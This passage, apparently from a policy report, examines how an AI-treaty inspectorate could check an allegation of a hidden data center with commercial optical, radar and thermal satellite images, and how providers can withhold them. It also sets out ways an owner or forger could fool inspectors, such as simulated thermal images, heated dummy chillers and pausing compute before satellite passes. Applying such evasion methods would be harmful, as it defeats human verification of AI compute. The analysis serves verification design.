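Only a few people should have access to the image and the order. The IAEA protects sensitive information in a similar way, according to its *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014). Staff see such information only if their duties require it, and the inspectors' network is separate from the rest of the agency's. The agency logs all activity on its systems, encrypts laptops and memory sticks, and has outside auditors check its security.

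Secrecy can conflict with the need to convince other governments. LandInfo's default license for a Vantor image covers one internal user, and adding users costs more. Kate van Dam, who runs SkyFi's government business, told CPM Defence Network that licensing limits, security approvals and separate contracts often delay military customers more than the satellites do. An inspectorate should therefore sign its contracts before anyone makes an allegation, and those contracts should include the right to show images to member governments.

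### If the provider itself is compromised

These precautions don't help if somebody at the provider alters the image before delivery, because the operator's hash would then match the altered file. But that person would have to know which site mattered, so the standing orders make both leaks and tampering harder.

Inspectors can also compare the new image with a Sentinel-2 image from the same week. This would expose an invented or missing hall, but not a change in the number of chillers. If someone erased 40 of the 80 chillers from the new image, inspectors would halve their estimate of the site's power, and they would need a sharp image from another operator to discover the mistake.

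A dishonest provider might also sell an old image as a new one. Inspectors can detect this by checking the length of shadows. On 20 October at 10:30 solar time, the hall's shadow should be about 21 m long, compared with 16 to 17 m in mid-March.

In 2026, *Washington Post* reporters had to test images from a much less trustworthy source, Iran, which had released satellite pictures of damage to American bases. CJR reports that they laid the pictures over older sharp images from Planet and recent coarse ones from Copernicus, the European program that includes Sentinel-2. The comparison suggested that Iran's pictures were genuine. In a separate search of older Planet images, the reporters found ten damaged or destroyed structures that Iran's pictures did not show. An inspectorate could therefore miss something important if it relied on a provider's selection of images, even if every image was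 genuine.

With three operators under three governments, the remaining tampering risk is that all three make the same false change. The companies, which compete with one another, would have to conspire, and each would need to know which site to alter.

### How nuclear inspectors use commercial images

Wasil and colleagues cite the IAEA's use of satellite images as a precedent for AI agreements. Andersson's *IAEA Safeguards* (2000), a study for the Swedish Nuclear Power Inspectorate, drew up a blueprint for using commercial images this way. By 2014 the IAEA had contracts with about 20 independent providers of such images. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports that its staff can choose images themselves, directly from a provider's online catalog.

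The IAEA's *Information collection and evaluation* explains that the agency routinely uses satellite images to check what governments report and to plan inspections. Its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) describes two cases from Iran that year. Iran reported an attack on its heavy water plant at Khondab on 27 March, and by 29 March the agency had seen severe damage there in commercial images. In an earlier, less conclusive case, the agency told Iran on 6 February that images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. The agency asked to inspect the relevant parts of the complex, but Iran repeated its position that normal inspections were impracticable. Three weeks later, Bloomberg Government's *Iran Seen Carrying Out Activity at Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026) reported that inspectors still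 didn't know what was happening at the bombed sites.

An insider's image would resemble what the IAEA calls third-party information, which a government, organization or individual volunteers about another state. This is a very small part of the information the agency uses. The agency has checked such information and judged some of it accurate and some of it not credible. When it decides to follow up, it first approaches the state concerned. An AI inspectorate should get its own image before approaching the state, because doing so would reveal its suspicion.

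Crisis Group reports that Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA, said the agency "does not take any information at face value". This did not satisfy Russia. According to LobeLog's *IAEA Intelligence Acquisition Practices*, the Russian representative, Grigory Berdennikov, objected in October 2014 that no proper mechanism guaranteed the accuracy and authenticity of the information, some of which could come from private individuals. An independent image partly answers that objection because it lets inspectors confirm that a building exists without relying on an anonymous source. They still depend on the source for what goes on inside.

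The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) describes strained budgets and lists the use of newer satellite data, such as radar and thermal, among 17 top priorities that need outside support. An AI inspectorate should learn from this and pay for at least its basic image orders from its own budget. If it depended on member governments to donate images, those governments would influence which sites it could see.

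### The invented case

In the invented case, the allegation arrives in October. Suppose the inspectors place the smallest order with each of the three operators and ask for no more than 5% cloud cover, at a total cost of $7,625. If each satellite gets five attempts with a 40% chance of a clear view each time, at least two of the three satellites should succeed about 98% of the time. The real figure would be somewhat lower because the satellites share the same weather.

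The inspectors could then check for a 250 by 100 m hall at the coordinates, a substation beside it, and 80 chillers. Even in the South Korean image, with its 0.4 m pixels, each chiller would be 30 pixels long and 6 wide. Two analysts could each count the chillers in a different operator's image without seeing the other's results.

But these images would show the site in October. The owner would have had seven months since 14 March to add or remove equipment, so even a count of 80 would not prove that there were 80 chillers in March. Archived Sentinel-2 images could confirm that the hall was standing in March, but they could not show how many machines were beside it or whether they were running. If no satellite took a sharp image around that date, the inspectors can't order one now.

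## Comparing optical, radar and thermal images

New optical images let inspectors see whether a hall stands at the coordinates and how many boxes stand beside it, but inspectors usually can't tell whether those boxes are working chillers or empty shells. Radar responds to metal and shape, and a thermal sensor responds to heat, so someone who built a site to look right from above would have to reproduce those properties too.

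| Part of the site | Optical | Radar | Thermal, at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat roof | Large, often pale rectangle | Mostly dark, with a bright line along the wall facing the satellite | Near air temperature or colder |
| Chillers | Rows of boxes with fans | Rows of bright spots | Warm if running |
| Substation | Gray slab with thin frames | Dense cluster of bright points | Transformers warm if carrying power |
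| Wire fence | Often visible only by its shadow | Thin bright line if it faces the satellite | Too thin to see |
| Exhaust air | Invisible | Invisible | Nearly invisible, but it warms the fans and grilles it passes |

Most of this table is based on general physics rather than tests on data centers. The Federation of American Scientists expects thermal images to show heat from walls, roofs, chillers and substations. However, it lists both thermal and radar images of data centers as subjects for future research.

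### Radar

A radar satellite sends pulses down at an angle and sorts the echoes by how long they take to return. Most commercial radar satellites use a wavelength of about 3 cm. A surface whose bumps are much smaller than that reflects the pulse away from the satellite like a mirror, so calm water, asphalt and smooth flat roofs look black. Where a wall meets the ground at a right angle, the pulse bounces off both and returns to the satellite.

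Metal reflects nearly all of a radar pulse, while dry plywood or canvas reflects much less. Chillers and substations look very bright in radar images because they are full of metal edges and corners. Painted plywood boxes that passed for chillers in an optical image would probably look too faint on radar. Empty shipping containers would not look too faint, because they are also metal.

Tall objects appear in the wrong place. The top of a wall is closer to the satellite than its foot, so its echo arrives sooner and the software places it nearer to the satellite. The building also blocks the pulses from reaching the ground behind it, which leaves a black strip called a radar shadow. On level ground:

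shift toward the satellite = height ÷ tan(angle)

length of the radar shadow = height × tan(angle)

The angle is measured between the radar beam and the vertical at the site. At 35°, the roof of the 15 m high hall in the invented case would appear shifted by about 21 m in the radar image, and the hall would hide about 10.5 m of ground from the radar. Inspectors can calculate the hall's height from either distance and use it, instead of the insider's figure, to check the sun's shadow in the submitted image.

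Buildings lean away from the satellite in an optical image and toward it in a radar image. If a forger made a fake radar image by filtering a fake optical one, the buildings would lean the wrong way.

The shift also makes chillers harder to count. Most radar satellites fly nearly over the poles and point to the side, so they image a site from roughly the east or the west. If the chillers stand against the east wall, echoes from the wall and roof overlap theirs in an image taken from the east, and the hall's radar shadow hides most of them in an image taken from the west. Chillers along the north or south wall, or more than about 20 m from the hall, would be easier to separate.

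Radar images are also grainy, because echoes from different points within a pixel can strengthen or cancel each other. At a pixel size of 0.25 m, a chiller would be 48 pixels long and about 10 wide, but inspectors should still expect to count chillers less reliably than in an optical image with 0.3 m pixels.

### Thermal images

Every surface gives off infrared radiation, and hotter surfaces give off more:

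radiation per square meter = ε × σ × T⁴

Here T is the temperature in kelvins, σ is a physical constant, and ε is the emissivity, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the material. Paint, concrete and plants have emissivities above 0.9, while bare polished metal can be below 0.2. Two surfaces at 15°C with emissivities of 0.95 and 0.90 would appear about 4°C apart to an analyst who assumed the same emissivity for both. A hot machine with a shiny metal lid can even look colder than the concrete around it.

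NASA's *Introduction to Thermal Remote Sensing and Applications in Urban Heat Island Mapping* (2026) discusses methods that reduce this error by separating temperature from emissivity. These methods typically compare several infrared wavelengths. Inspectors can also compare the same machine on different nights, since its material stays the same. They should trust differences within an image more than its absolute temperatures. *HeatMat* (2026), a simulator for urban planners, reproduced the pattern of warm and cool areas in a Landsat image of Detroit but not the temperatures. The *HeatMat* paper attributes the mismatch to the Landsat image not being corrected for the atmosphere or emissivity.

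Sunlight is a bigger problem, because it can make a roof much hotter than the grass around it even if the building is empty. Night images are therefore more useful, ideally from just before dawn, when roofs and pavement have lost most of the previous day's heat. According to ESA, the British company SatVu's satellites have mid-wave infrared sensors, and at those wavelengths reflected sunlight can be mistaken for heat. Night images avoid this problem too. Clouds block thermal infrared as well as visible light. Wind and rain can cool a warm machine enough to hide it.

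A thermal satellite mainly records the fans, grilles and casings that exhaust air has warmed. It barely detects the air because engineers choose wavelengths at which air is nearly transparent. ASU News' *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026) gives an idea of how warm these parts might get. Between June and October 2025, Arizona State University researchers drove cars with temperature sensors around four data centers near Phoenix, ranging from 36 to 169 MW. Air left the cooling equipment 8 to 14°C warmer than the surrounding air, but downwind of the sites the average difference was less than 1°C. Inspectors should therefore look for heat at the cooling equipment rather than in the surrounding neighborhood.

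Exhaust temperature doesn't give them the site's power either, because the heat a chiller removes depends on two things:

heat removed per second = mass of air per second × specific heat of air × temperature rise

The satellite image gives at best a rough idea of the temperature rise. Many chillers slow their fans when there is less heat to remove, so a lightly loaded chiller can blow out air about as warm as a busy one.

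Pixel size limits the result further. Suppose a chiller's top is 10°C warmer than the slab around it. In an image with 3.5 m pixels, a pixel centered on the chiller would look about 7°C warmer than the slab, because the chiller covers 69% of the pixel. All 80 chillers cover 2,304 m², so even if they fit into one 100 m Landsat pixel, they would raise its temperature by only 2.3°C. The weather or a change of roof material could easily hide a difference that small.

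### What satellites have measured so far

The sharpest public thermal image of a working site, published by SatVu (2025) with 3.5 m pixels, shows a large bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. In *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas*, Lagonsin (2026) reports that the company says the image shows heat at the cooling systems, transformers and electrical yards. This is good evidence that such equipment can stand out in thermal images taken from orbit. The company also described the image as showing activity inside the data center, but the sensor could record only the heat of outside surfaces, and AI chips could have produced the same heat.

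Inspectors should also check when an image was taken. SatVu released this picture in December 2025 and called it "near-real-time", but *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* says HotSat-1 most likely took it in 2023. That satellite failed in December 2023, and its replacement launched on 30 March 2026. If an insider offered a SatVu image supposedly taken on 14 March 2026, inspectors could reject the date immediately.

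SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* argues that heat from chillers and substations reveals when a data center starts operating. This is plausible, but SatVu sells thermal images, so an inspectorate should first test the idea on declared data centers whose power use it knows, including some that are switched off.

A poster from HAQAST (2025), a NASA-supported research team, shows the QTS Atlanta 1 data center in a relatively coarse Landsat 8 thermal image covering January to June 2022. The building looks warmer than its surroundings, but a large warehouse might also look warm. The researchers plan to study how the heat of several data centers has changed over time, which would be a better way to tell a data center from a warehouse.

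A much larger study, *The data heat island effect* (Marinoni, Lio' and colleagues, 2026), estimates that the land surface warms by 2°C on average after an AI data center starts operating. Fortune (2026) reports that the study used NASA temperature data from 2004 to 2024 for the areas around more than 6,000 data centers. At first sight, this suggests that inspectors could use a free satellite image to tell whether a site is running.

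In a rebuttal on his blog, Masley argues that the study mainly measured new buildings. He estimates that the roofs and roads are 20 to 35°C hotter than grass on a sunny day. Each pixel in the NASA data is 0.5 to 1 km wide, so it averages buildings with their surroundings. Replacing 25,000 m² of grass with roof and pavement that is 20°C hotter raises the average of a 0.5 km pixel by 2°C. The hall in the invented case has exactly that area, so it could produce the whole effect even if it were empty.

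Masley also calculates whether exhaust heat could warm the land. If all the heat from a 100 MW data center reached the ground within 1.6 km, it would add at most 12.5 watts per square meter. Keeping the ground 1.5°C warmer would take at least 15. With a more realistic 2 to 5% of the heat reaching the ground, he calculates that the land would warm by 0.02 to 0.05°C.

Masley's explanation doesn't account for why the temperature jumped when the data centers opened rather than earlier, when the buildings went up. He suspects that the opening dates are imprecise but admits he can't explain the jump. Waste heat doesn't explain it well either, because operators usually fill a data center with computers over months or years, which should have caused a gradual rise. His arithmetic is convincing enough that an inspectorate shouldn't treat this kind of warming as a sign of computing.

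For sites with their own power plants, air pollution may be a better sign. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) describes how researchers detected exhaust from the gas plant that powers Colossus 2, a data center in Memphis that needed nearly 1,000 MW for its computers in July 2026. They used TEMPO, a NASA instrument that scans the contiguous United States every hour. Its pixels are about 2 by 4.5 km, so it can't separate the plant's exhaust from that of close neighbors. The plant is in another state, about 1.5 km from the data center, so an image of the hall alone could miss it. The method wouldn't help in the invented case if the site takes its power from the grid.

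### Current radar and thermal satellites

The sharpest commercial radar images now have smaller pixels than the best commercial optical images, while thermal images remain much coarser.

| Satellites | Sensor | Pixel size | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight (Space42, United Arab Emirates) | Radar | 0.25 m | Five satellites in orbit |
| Iceye's fifth generation (Finland) | Radar | 0.11 m | Announced in November 2026 |
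| Sentinel-1 (European Union) | Radar | 10 m | Free |
| HotSat-2 (SatVu, United Kingdom) | Thermal | 3.5 m | In commercial operation |
| ECOSTRESS (NASA) | Thermal | About 70 m | Free |
| Landsat (United States) | Thermal | 100 m | Free |

The three newest Foresight satellites became fully operational on 9 June, according to Kelevitch (2026) in *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence*. The 11 cm resolution reported by Jewett (2026) in *Iceye’s Fifth Generation SAR Satellite Built for 11cm Resolution* is a design figure, so inspectors can't yet count on radar images that sharp.

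HotSat-2 began commercial operations in June, according to SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026). Its first public images showed energy sites in Cuba, India and Australia. Developments Today's *A new thermal eye on global energy infrastructure* reports that SatVu saw reduced activity at India's Jamnagar refinery in one of these images. An inspectorate would want similar information about a data center, although a refinery has much hotter equipment.

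### When two sensors count as two sources

A forger can fake a second optical image by rendering the same fake building from another angle. Faking a radar or thermal image requires additional information, such as which parts are metal and how warm each surface is. Errors in this information can reveal the fake, but a careful forger can get it right. Engineers have long simulated radar images from three-dimensional models. *HeatMat* estimated the properties of surfaces from satellite images and computed a temperature map of a Detroit district at 3 m per pixel, slightly finer than the HotSat-2 satellite's images. A forger could adapt that method to make a thermal image of a data center that doesn't exist.

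If an insider sends optical, radar and thermal images that agree with each other, inspectors still can't tell whether they are real, because a forger could have made all three consistent. The comparison becomes useful when the inspectorate orders at least one of the images itself. A forger then has to predict what a satellite will record on a day, from an angle and with a sensor that the forger did not choose.

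An image from an online map and one from a reseller can come from the same source, as can two orders placed through different sellers. In the guide by the Federation of American Scientists, some pictures are credited to Google and others to Apollo Mapping, but Airbus satellites took both kinds. Inspectors who found a site in Google Earth and then bought the same scene from a reseller would still have only one observation.

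Processing can also make images depend on each other. Software can sharpen a coarse thermal image with edges taken from an optical one. If the optical image contains a fake hall, the hall's outline will also appear in the sharpened thermal image, so inspectors should ask for the unsharpened thermal data.

Sharing a manufacturer matters less, because an image from each fleet is still a separate measurement of the site, and a forger outside the companies could control neither. Kelevitch points out that Space42 made the Foresight satellites in partnership with Iceye, so the Foresight and Iceye fleets could share a technical flaw, and Finland may have influence over both.

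Comparing images from different sensors with the same owner gives partial protection. CJR reports that in May 2026 Reuters used Sentinel-1, Sentinel-2 and Sentinel-3 images to identify a suspected oil spill near Iran's Kharg Island. Oil smooths the small waves on the sea, so a spill looks dark on radar, but calm water can too. An optical image can help tell them apart. Comparing the images protects against misreading one sensor, but not against someone with access to the whole European program. To support a serious accusation, inspectors need images from different sensors and different operators.

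### The *Washington Post* and the Iranian images

The *Washington Post* tested Iranian pictures that state-affiliated media had been publishing since the start of the war. According to NDTV, the pictures got little coverage because people feared they were fabricated. Reporters couldn't buy recent images of the region from American companies because the companies were withholding them.

For an investigation published in May, *Post* reporters located 128 of the Iranian images and compared them with Sentinel-2 images and, where they had any, Planet images. The New Arab's *Iran destroyed much more at US military sites than previously acknowledged* (2026) reports that they verified 109 images and found no manipulation in any of the Iranian ones. The comparison with Sentinel-2 was inconclusive for the other 19, so the reporters left those out of their damage count.

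The reporters counted 217 damaged or destroyed structures and 11 pieces of equipment at 15 American military sites, far more than the US government had acknowledged. The structures included hangars, barracks and fuel depots. At Ali al-Salem Air Base in Kuwait, Iranian media had marked nine damaged fuel bladders, and the reporters confirmed the damage with Planet images.

This comparison used only optical images, but the sources were independent, and Iran had no control over the European archive. A large burned building is visible in a Sentinel-2 image at 10 m per pixel, but a wrecked truck added to a genuine picture of a burned hangar would not have been detectable by comparison with one. The result is therefore strong evidence about buildings and weaker evidence about vehicles and small equipment, except where Planet had a sharp image from after the strike. Evan Hill, one of the reporters,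 told CJR that newer Planet images would have let his team analyze the damage more precisely and be fully confident that the Iranian pictures were genuine.

The 19 inconclusive images, 15% of those the reporters had located, show why it is useful to have a third category between genuine and fake. Calling these images fake would have been wrong, and including them would have made the count less reliable.

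Later investigations supported the main finding. In September, the Pentagon's inspector general reported damage to hundreds of buildings and structures, according to ABC News' *Photos show extensive damage to US Middle East bases* (2026). In October, an Associated Press analysis of images from several providers, published in ABC News' *Iran targeted US air defenses then hit aircraft and buildings* (2026), found that more than 115 strikes had caused damage at 26 sites through August. The AP's figures aren't directly comparable with the *Post*'s because the AP counted strikes and covered a longer period.

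Even so, the Iranian set lacked the ten damaged or destroyed structures that the *Post*'s reporters found in Planet images, and Truthout notes that the newspaper did not consider its own count complete. Iran would presumably have been glad to show those ten, so it may have lacked images of them or overlooked them. It had a clearer reason to leave out its misses, and nobody can work out from pictures of successful strikes how many missiles and drones failed to hit anything.

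A government that wanted to accuse a rival of hiding a data center could select genuine images in the same way, and they would pass every test for forgery. For example, builders commonly test the cooling with load banks, which are large electric heaters, before they install chips. A thermal image taken during that test would show hot chillers beside a hall with no chips in it. The accuser could also supply a picture of the one site that looks suspicious and leave out five similar sites that turned out to be ordinary warehouses. Inspectors can reduce this risk by choosing the image dates themselves and looking at comparable sites nearby.

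### The invented case

Suppose the new optical images from October show the hall, the substation and 80 boxes that look like chillers. The inspectors then order a radar image with 0.25 m pixels. It should show a dark roof and a bright line 250 m or 100 m long, depending on which wall faces the satellite. If the beam arrives at 35° from the vertical and the radar shadow is about 10.5 m long, the hall is 15 m high, as the submitted image suggests. The substation should appear as a dense patch of bright points about 150 m by 100 m. Bright rows where the chillers should be would rule out painted canvas, but empty metal boxes could also produce them.

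Inspectors could also look for the hall in free Sentinel-1 radar images from March. The hall would fill as many pixels as in a Sentinel-2 image, and radar works through clouds. This would give them evidence from around 14 March from a different sensor than the one used for the archived optical images.

To check whether the cooling is running, the inspectors order HotSat-2 images from several clear nights, shortly before dawn if the satellite's orbit allows. A running site should have warm strips along the rows of chillers and warm spots at the transformers. Roof temperature is a poor indicator because the insulation keeps most of the heat in. Inspectors can't distinguish individual chillers, but they might see that only half of a row is warm, which would suggest that the owner hasn't filled the hall yet.

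Warm chillers would mean that something at the site was probably giving off heat that night, but they wouldn't confirm the insider's 100 MW. Based on Masley's figure for how fast outdoor surfaces lose heat, only about 0.2 to 0.35 MW of electric heaters would keep the tops of 80 empty boxes 10°C warmer than the air in a light breeze. Warm transformers would make that trick less likely, because the owner would have to fake their heat too.

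Cold chillers on one night would not show that the site is generally idle. SatVu has only one thermal satellite in service, so an owner who knew its orbit could pause the computers before it passed and restart them afterward. The owner would lose much more computing time by doing this every clear night for a month, and wouldn't know which nights the inspectors had ordered an image.

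## When providers withhold or delay images

An inspectorate can order new images only if a provider will sell them. During the 2026 war with Iran, the two major American providers, Planet and Vantor, stopped releasing recent images of much of the Middle East, and Planet told its customers that the US government had asked for this. Planet calls this a "withhold", which means that a provider refuses or delays releasing images of an area, by its own decision or at a government's request. Under an AI agreement, a government suspected of a violation could itself request a withhold.

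### Planet and Vantor

Many journalists relied on Planet's near-daily images. On 6 March, a week into the war, the company put a four-day delay on new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones, according to CJR. AFP's *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay* (2026) reported on 10 March that the delay was now two weeks and also covered all of Iran and nearby allied bases. Planet said it had consulted experts inside and outside government, and that it wanted to stop adversaries from using its images to attack allied personnel and civilians.

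On 4 April the hold became indefinite. Planet told customers by email that the US government had asked all providers to "voluntarily implement an indefinite withhold of imagery" in a designated area. The hold went back to 8 March, so it covered images that should already have been released under the two-week delay. Planet said it would still release some images case by case, for urgent needs or in the public interest.

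But a Vantor spokesman told CJR that the company had received no explicit request from the US government and was following its own long-standing policy for times of conflict. Planet's email could still be accurate if the request reached Vantor in a less explicit form or not at all. Four smaller companies, BlackSky, Iceye, Satellogic and Capella Space, didn't answer CJR's questions, so it isn't clear how many providers complied.

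Planet reopened its archive in early July. *Satellite photos show scope of damage to Iran* (Israel National News, 2026) reports that the company released roughly 250,000 images taken from 9 March onward, which showed destruction at nearly 800 Iranian military sites. Planet had evidently kept photographing the region while the archive was closed.

The current situation is less certain. Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026), published on 29 November, and NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026), published on 2 December, both summarize reporting by the *New York Times*, which Militarnyi traces to an opinion piece of 11 November. Neither gives a date for any new restriction, although both read like news of one. Militarnyi says the restrictions also covered Gaza and southern Lebanon,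 that access was limited for much of the year, and that Planet had partly restored it by the time the piece was written. At least some recent images are being released. Abdel-Ghani's *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (2026), an article about the same piece, includes a Planet picture of a Saudi airport taken on 18 September, although Planet may have released it as an exception.

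### Delays in Europe

The European Union's Copernicus program, which supplies the free Sentinel images, has also delayed images. On 26 May, American officials asked the EU to hold back Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 images of part of the Gulf of Oman for 24 hours. The EU's member governments agreed on 13 July in the Council of the EU's *Decisión (PESC) 2026/1716 del Consejo* (2026). By then the United States had resumed its attacks on Iran (Al Arabiya, *EU grants US request to delay satellite images’ release*, 2026). The coordinates in the decision enclose roughly 100,000 km² of open sea, so the delay was presumably meant to protect ships.

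Two weeks after publishing the decision, the EU declared it void, according to Noovo Info's *L'UE restreint la diffusion de ses images satellitaires au Moyen-Orient* (2026). Then, in late October, Bellingcat revealed that since March Copernicus had been publishing images of Gaza City, the Israeli coast and part of the West Bank more than 24 hours late. On 5 November the European Commission admitted that it had "restrictive measures" in place but wouldn't say where, because such procedures are secret unless the member governments decide otherwise. Hunterbrook's *EU Restricts Public Access to Satellite Imagery Over Red Sea* describes a similar pattern over the Red Sea, with images missing for 24 to 48 hours at a time.

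A day's delay hardly matters to someone checking a building. Geoawesome likewise says the 24-hour rule makes Copernicus less useful for following fast events but not for documenting them later. Unannounced withholding is more troubling, because a gap in the archive could then be due to a technical fault or a government with something to hide.

| Provider | Withheld or delayed in 2026 | Reason given | Latest known position |
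|---|---|---|---|
| Planet | Iran, Iraq, the Gulf states and other conflict zones | Request from the US government | Partly restored by November |
| Vantor | Parts of the Middle East | Its own policy | Unclear |
| Copernicus | Eastern Mediterranean, Red Sea, Gulf of Aden, Gulf of Oman | Protecting European interests | Still delayed in early November, according to Bellingcat |
| Airbus | Nothing confirmed | Declined to discuss its policy | Sold images of the region in the spring |

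### How governments get images withheld

Since 1992, licenses from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration have let the US government order American satellite operators to withhold images on national security grounds, under a provision known as shutter control. Because the order goes to a satellite company and not to a newspaper, it largely avoids the constitutional protections for the press. A 2020 update says restrictions must apply to the "smallest area and for the shortest period necessary".

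According to CJR, the government has never formally used this power. It has restricted access to images in other ways. In October 2001, at the start of the war in Afghanistan, the Pentagon bought all the available tasking on the only commercial satellite that could photograph the country in high resolution, so other customers couldn't order images. In 2026 the government asked companies to withhold images voluntarily. The limits in the 2020 update presumably don't apply to a voluntary request, and customers have no government order to challenge in court.

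The US government is satellite companies' largest customer, so they have good reason to agree when it asks them to withhold or delay images. *США ограничивают доступ к спутниковым снимкам Ирана и зон конфликта* (Rudich, 2026) reports that some operators get up to 59% of their revenue from American defense and intelligence agencies, though the figure is third-hand, from an Israeli broadcaster's account of a *New York Times* investigation. Planet's defense and intelligence business grew by more than 50% last year. The government may soon have more leverage, since the House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence for a new plan to regulate satellite companies that work for the government.

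In May 2024, Ukraine announced that unnamed satellite companies had agreed to limit the distribution of images of its territory, because Russia could exploit them. A country with an undeclared data center would want the same kind of agreement.

### Protecting troops or avoiding embarrassment

The military argument for withholding images is that a recent image can show where aircraft, ships and missile launchers are, and an enemy without good satellites could buy it. American officials and members of Congress suspected that Iran was choosing targets this way. Rudich reports that data from foreign satellites had helped Iran carry out deadly strikes on American bases in the Gulf.

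However, CJR found no evidence that Iran had used images from any American company, and Iran has other sources. In May the United States sanctioned three Chinese firms for supplying Iran with satellite images. Kevin O'Connell, a former head of the US Office of Space Commerce, said that foreign competitors, including Chinese ones, quickly offered images of the places American companies had stopped showing. If so, withholding the images kept them from journalists and aid organizations more than from Iran.

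Critics also object to how long the images were withheld. Sam Lair of the James Martin Center thinks two weeks would have been enough to prevent targeting, and guesses that earlier images had embarrassed the government. Those images had helped journalists show that an American strike had probably hit a school, killing 175 people, and that damage to American bases was worse than officials had acknowledged. Bill Greer, a former project manager at Vantor's predecessor, also doubts that the purpose was only to protect troops.

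Lair's argument is persuasive for anything that moves. An old image is still useful for aiming at buildings, but Iran could have used images from before 8 March for that. Withholding images for a long time has one other military use, which is to stop an enemy from seeing which of its strikes missed. That could justify withholding images of attacked bases for more than two weeks. It is a poor reason to withhold images of Gaza and southern Lebanon, and embarrassment could still be a second motive in every case.

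### What investigators used instead

Researchers turned to European, South American and Asian satellites, often through resellers such as Australia's Soar and Germany's UP42. Airbus charged in the low hundreds of dollars for a single image. The *New York Times* used Copernicus images to show how extensively Israel had destroyed towns in southern Lebanon, and Bellingcat had a tool that finds probable damage in Sentinel-1 radar data. The *Washington Post* checked pictures released by Iran.

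*New Lines Magazine* combined several weak sources to investigate Israeli strikes on oil depots in Tehran. The journalist Chris Osieck and his colleagues modeled the smoke plumes and wind using images from weather and environmental satellites and geolocated videos from social media. When they needed more detail, the magazine bought images from Airbus.

Other questions were much harder to answer without sharp images. Abdel-Ghani lists what type of building was destroyed, what weapon was used and what state Iran's nuclear program was in. Strick says withholding images did the most harm in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, when the facts are still in dispute. A Bellingcat researcher said in a Storybench article, reprinted by GIJN, that the two-week delay mainly made his group less certain early on, and that older images still helped it locate photographs and study infrastructure.

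An AI inspectorate would have one advantage over these journalists, because a data center takes more than a year to build and stays in one place. But its inspectors couldn't count the chillers without sharp images.

### When the suspect can ask for the withhold

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would put the United States and China in charge as the first members of its Executive Council. Both countries have important satellite companies, and most of the leading AI development takes place there. An inspectorate investigating a site in either country could find that that country's companies won't sell it images.

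Providers could also withhold images of a government's own territory. Rudich mentions gaps over Edwards air base in California, as well as in Djibouti, Cyprus, Crete and South Sudan.

But hiding a single building this way would be risky because the gap would attract attention. Apple Maps blurs small areas around water towers and power stations in Kuwait that are visible on Google's maps. "Blurring removes information, but it also creates it," Strick writes in a comment quoted in the newsletter Indicator. A government hiding a data center would do better to have images of a whole region withheld, ideally during a war or military exercise that provides another reason for withholding them.

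Suppose the site in the invented case was in such a region, and an indefinite withhold that began on 8 March was still in force when the allegation arrived in October. Planet's archive would then end six days before the date of the submitted image. This would have little effect on the check on construction, because the hall should have had its roof by the previous October, and Sentinel-2 images would still arrive a day or two late.

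The inspectors would have trouble getting new images. They had planned to order them from American, French and South Korean operators, with about a 98% chance of getting at least two clear ones. Without the American operator, both remaining orders would have to succeed. With five attempts per order and a 40% chance of clear sky on each attempt, each order has about a 92% chance of success, so the chance that both succeed is 0.92², or about 85%. Getting back to 98% would take nine attempts per order, or nearly two months if each satellite can try every six days. If the French operator also refused, the inspectors would have no second sharp image for comparison.

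Some images would never be taken if a provider withheld its service. Planet could release its pictures in July because its satellites photograph nearly everything, whether or not a customer orders it. The sharpest satellites mostly photograph what customers order, so if an operator refuses an order, there may be no image to release later. If images were withheld for several months, the site's owner could remove all 80 chillers in that time, and Sentinel-2 images wouldn't show the change.

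### Keeping access

The cheapest remedy is to have contracts with image providers in several countries before anyone makes an allegation. The inspectorate has to consider which governments cooperate with each other. The EU agreed to delay its own images at Washington's request, and the United States could ask the same of its allies France and South Korea. At least one contract should therefore be with an operator whose government is on poor terms with the suspect's. That government might welcome the accusation, so the inspectors would still need to compare the operator's images with others.

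Contracts can also make quiet requests to withhold images less effective. An operator can't promise to disobey a legal order, but it could promise to deliver images to the inspectorate unless it receives one, to report any request to withhold them, and to keep taking images even when it can't deliver them. Some companies might refuse these terms for fear of losing their largest customer, but the inspectorate would learn this in advance.

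Germany has bought a stronger form of access. Planet Labs' *Planet Awarded Landmark German Federal Contract* (2026) announces that German civil authorities will get exclusive tasking on dedicated satellites, with the data stored on European servers. This should protect Germany from being outbid, as other customers were in 2001, and make it harder for anyone to cut off its access to images it already has. Whether it would protect access to new images is less clear, because Planet is an American company.

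The inspectorate should also keep its own archive and add to it continuously, rather than start downloading when an allegation arrives. Customers who had saved Planet's images as they came out would have kept everything released before the withholding began. Since inspectors don't know where an undeclared site will turn up, the archive has to cover whole countries. Sentinel-2 provides that coverage for free at 10 m per pixel. At 0.3 m, covering a country of a million square kilometers once would cost about $15 million, even at the lowest archive price of about $15 per km², and many of the images would never have been taken. The inspectorate also can't assume that the free archives will continue. CJR reports that the Trump administration has defunded the next Landsat mission and told NASA to study whether commercial providers could take over.

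A more ambitious remedy is for the inspectorate to have its own satellite. Greer's nonprofit, Common Space, is trying to build a satellite for journalists and humanitarian groups, one that no government can influence through funding. The project still needs capital, safeguards against misuse and a legal home outside the United States. Rudich reports that independent consortia plan to launch satellites in 2028.

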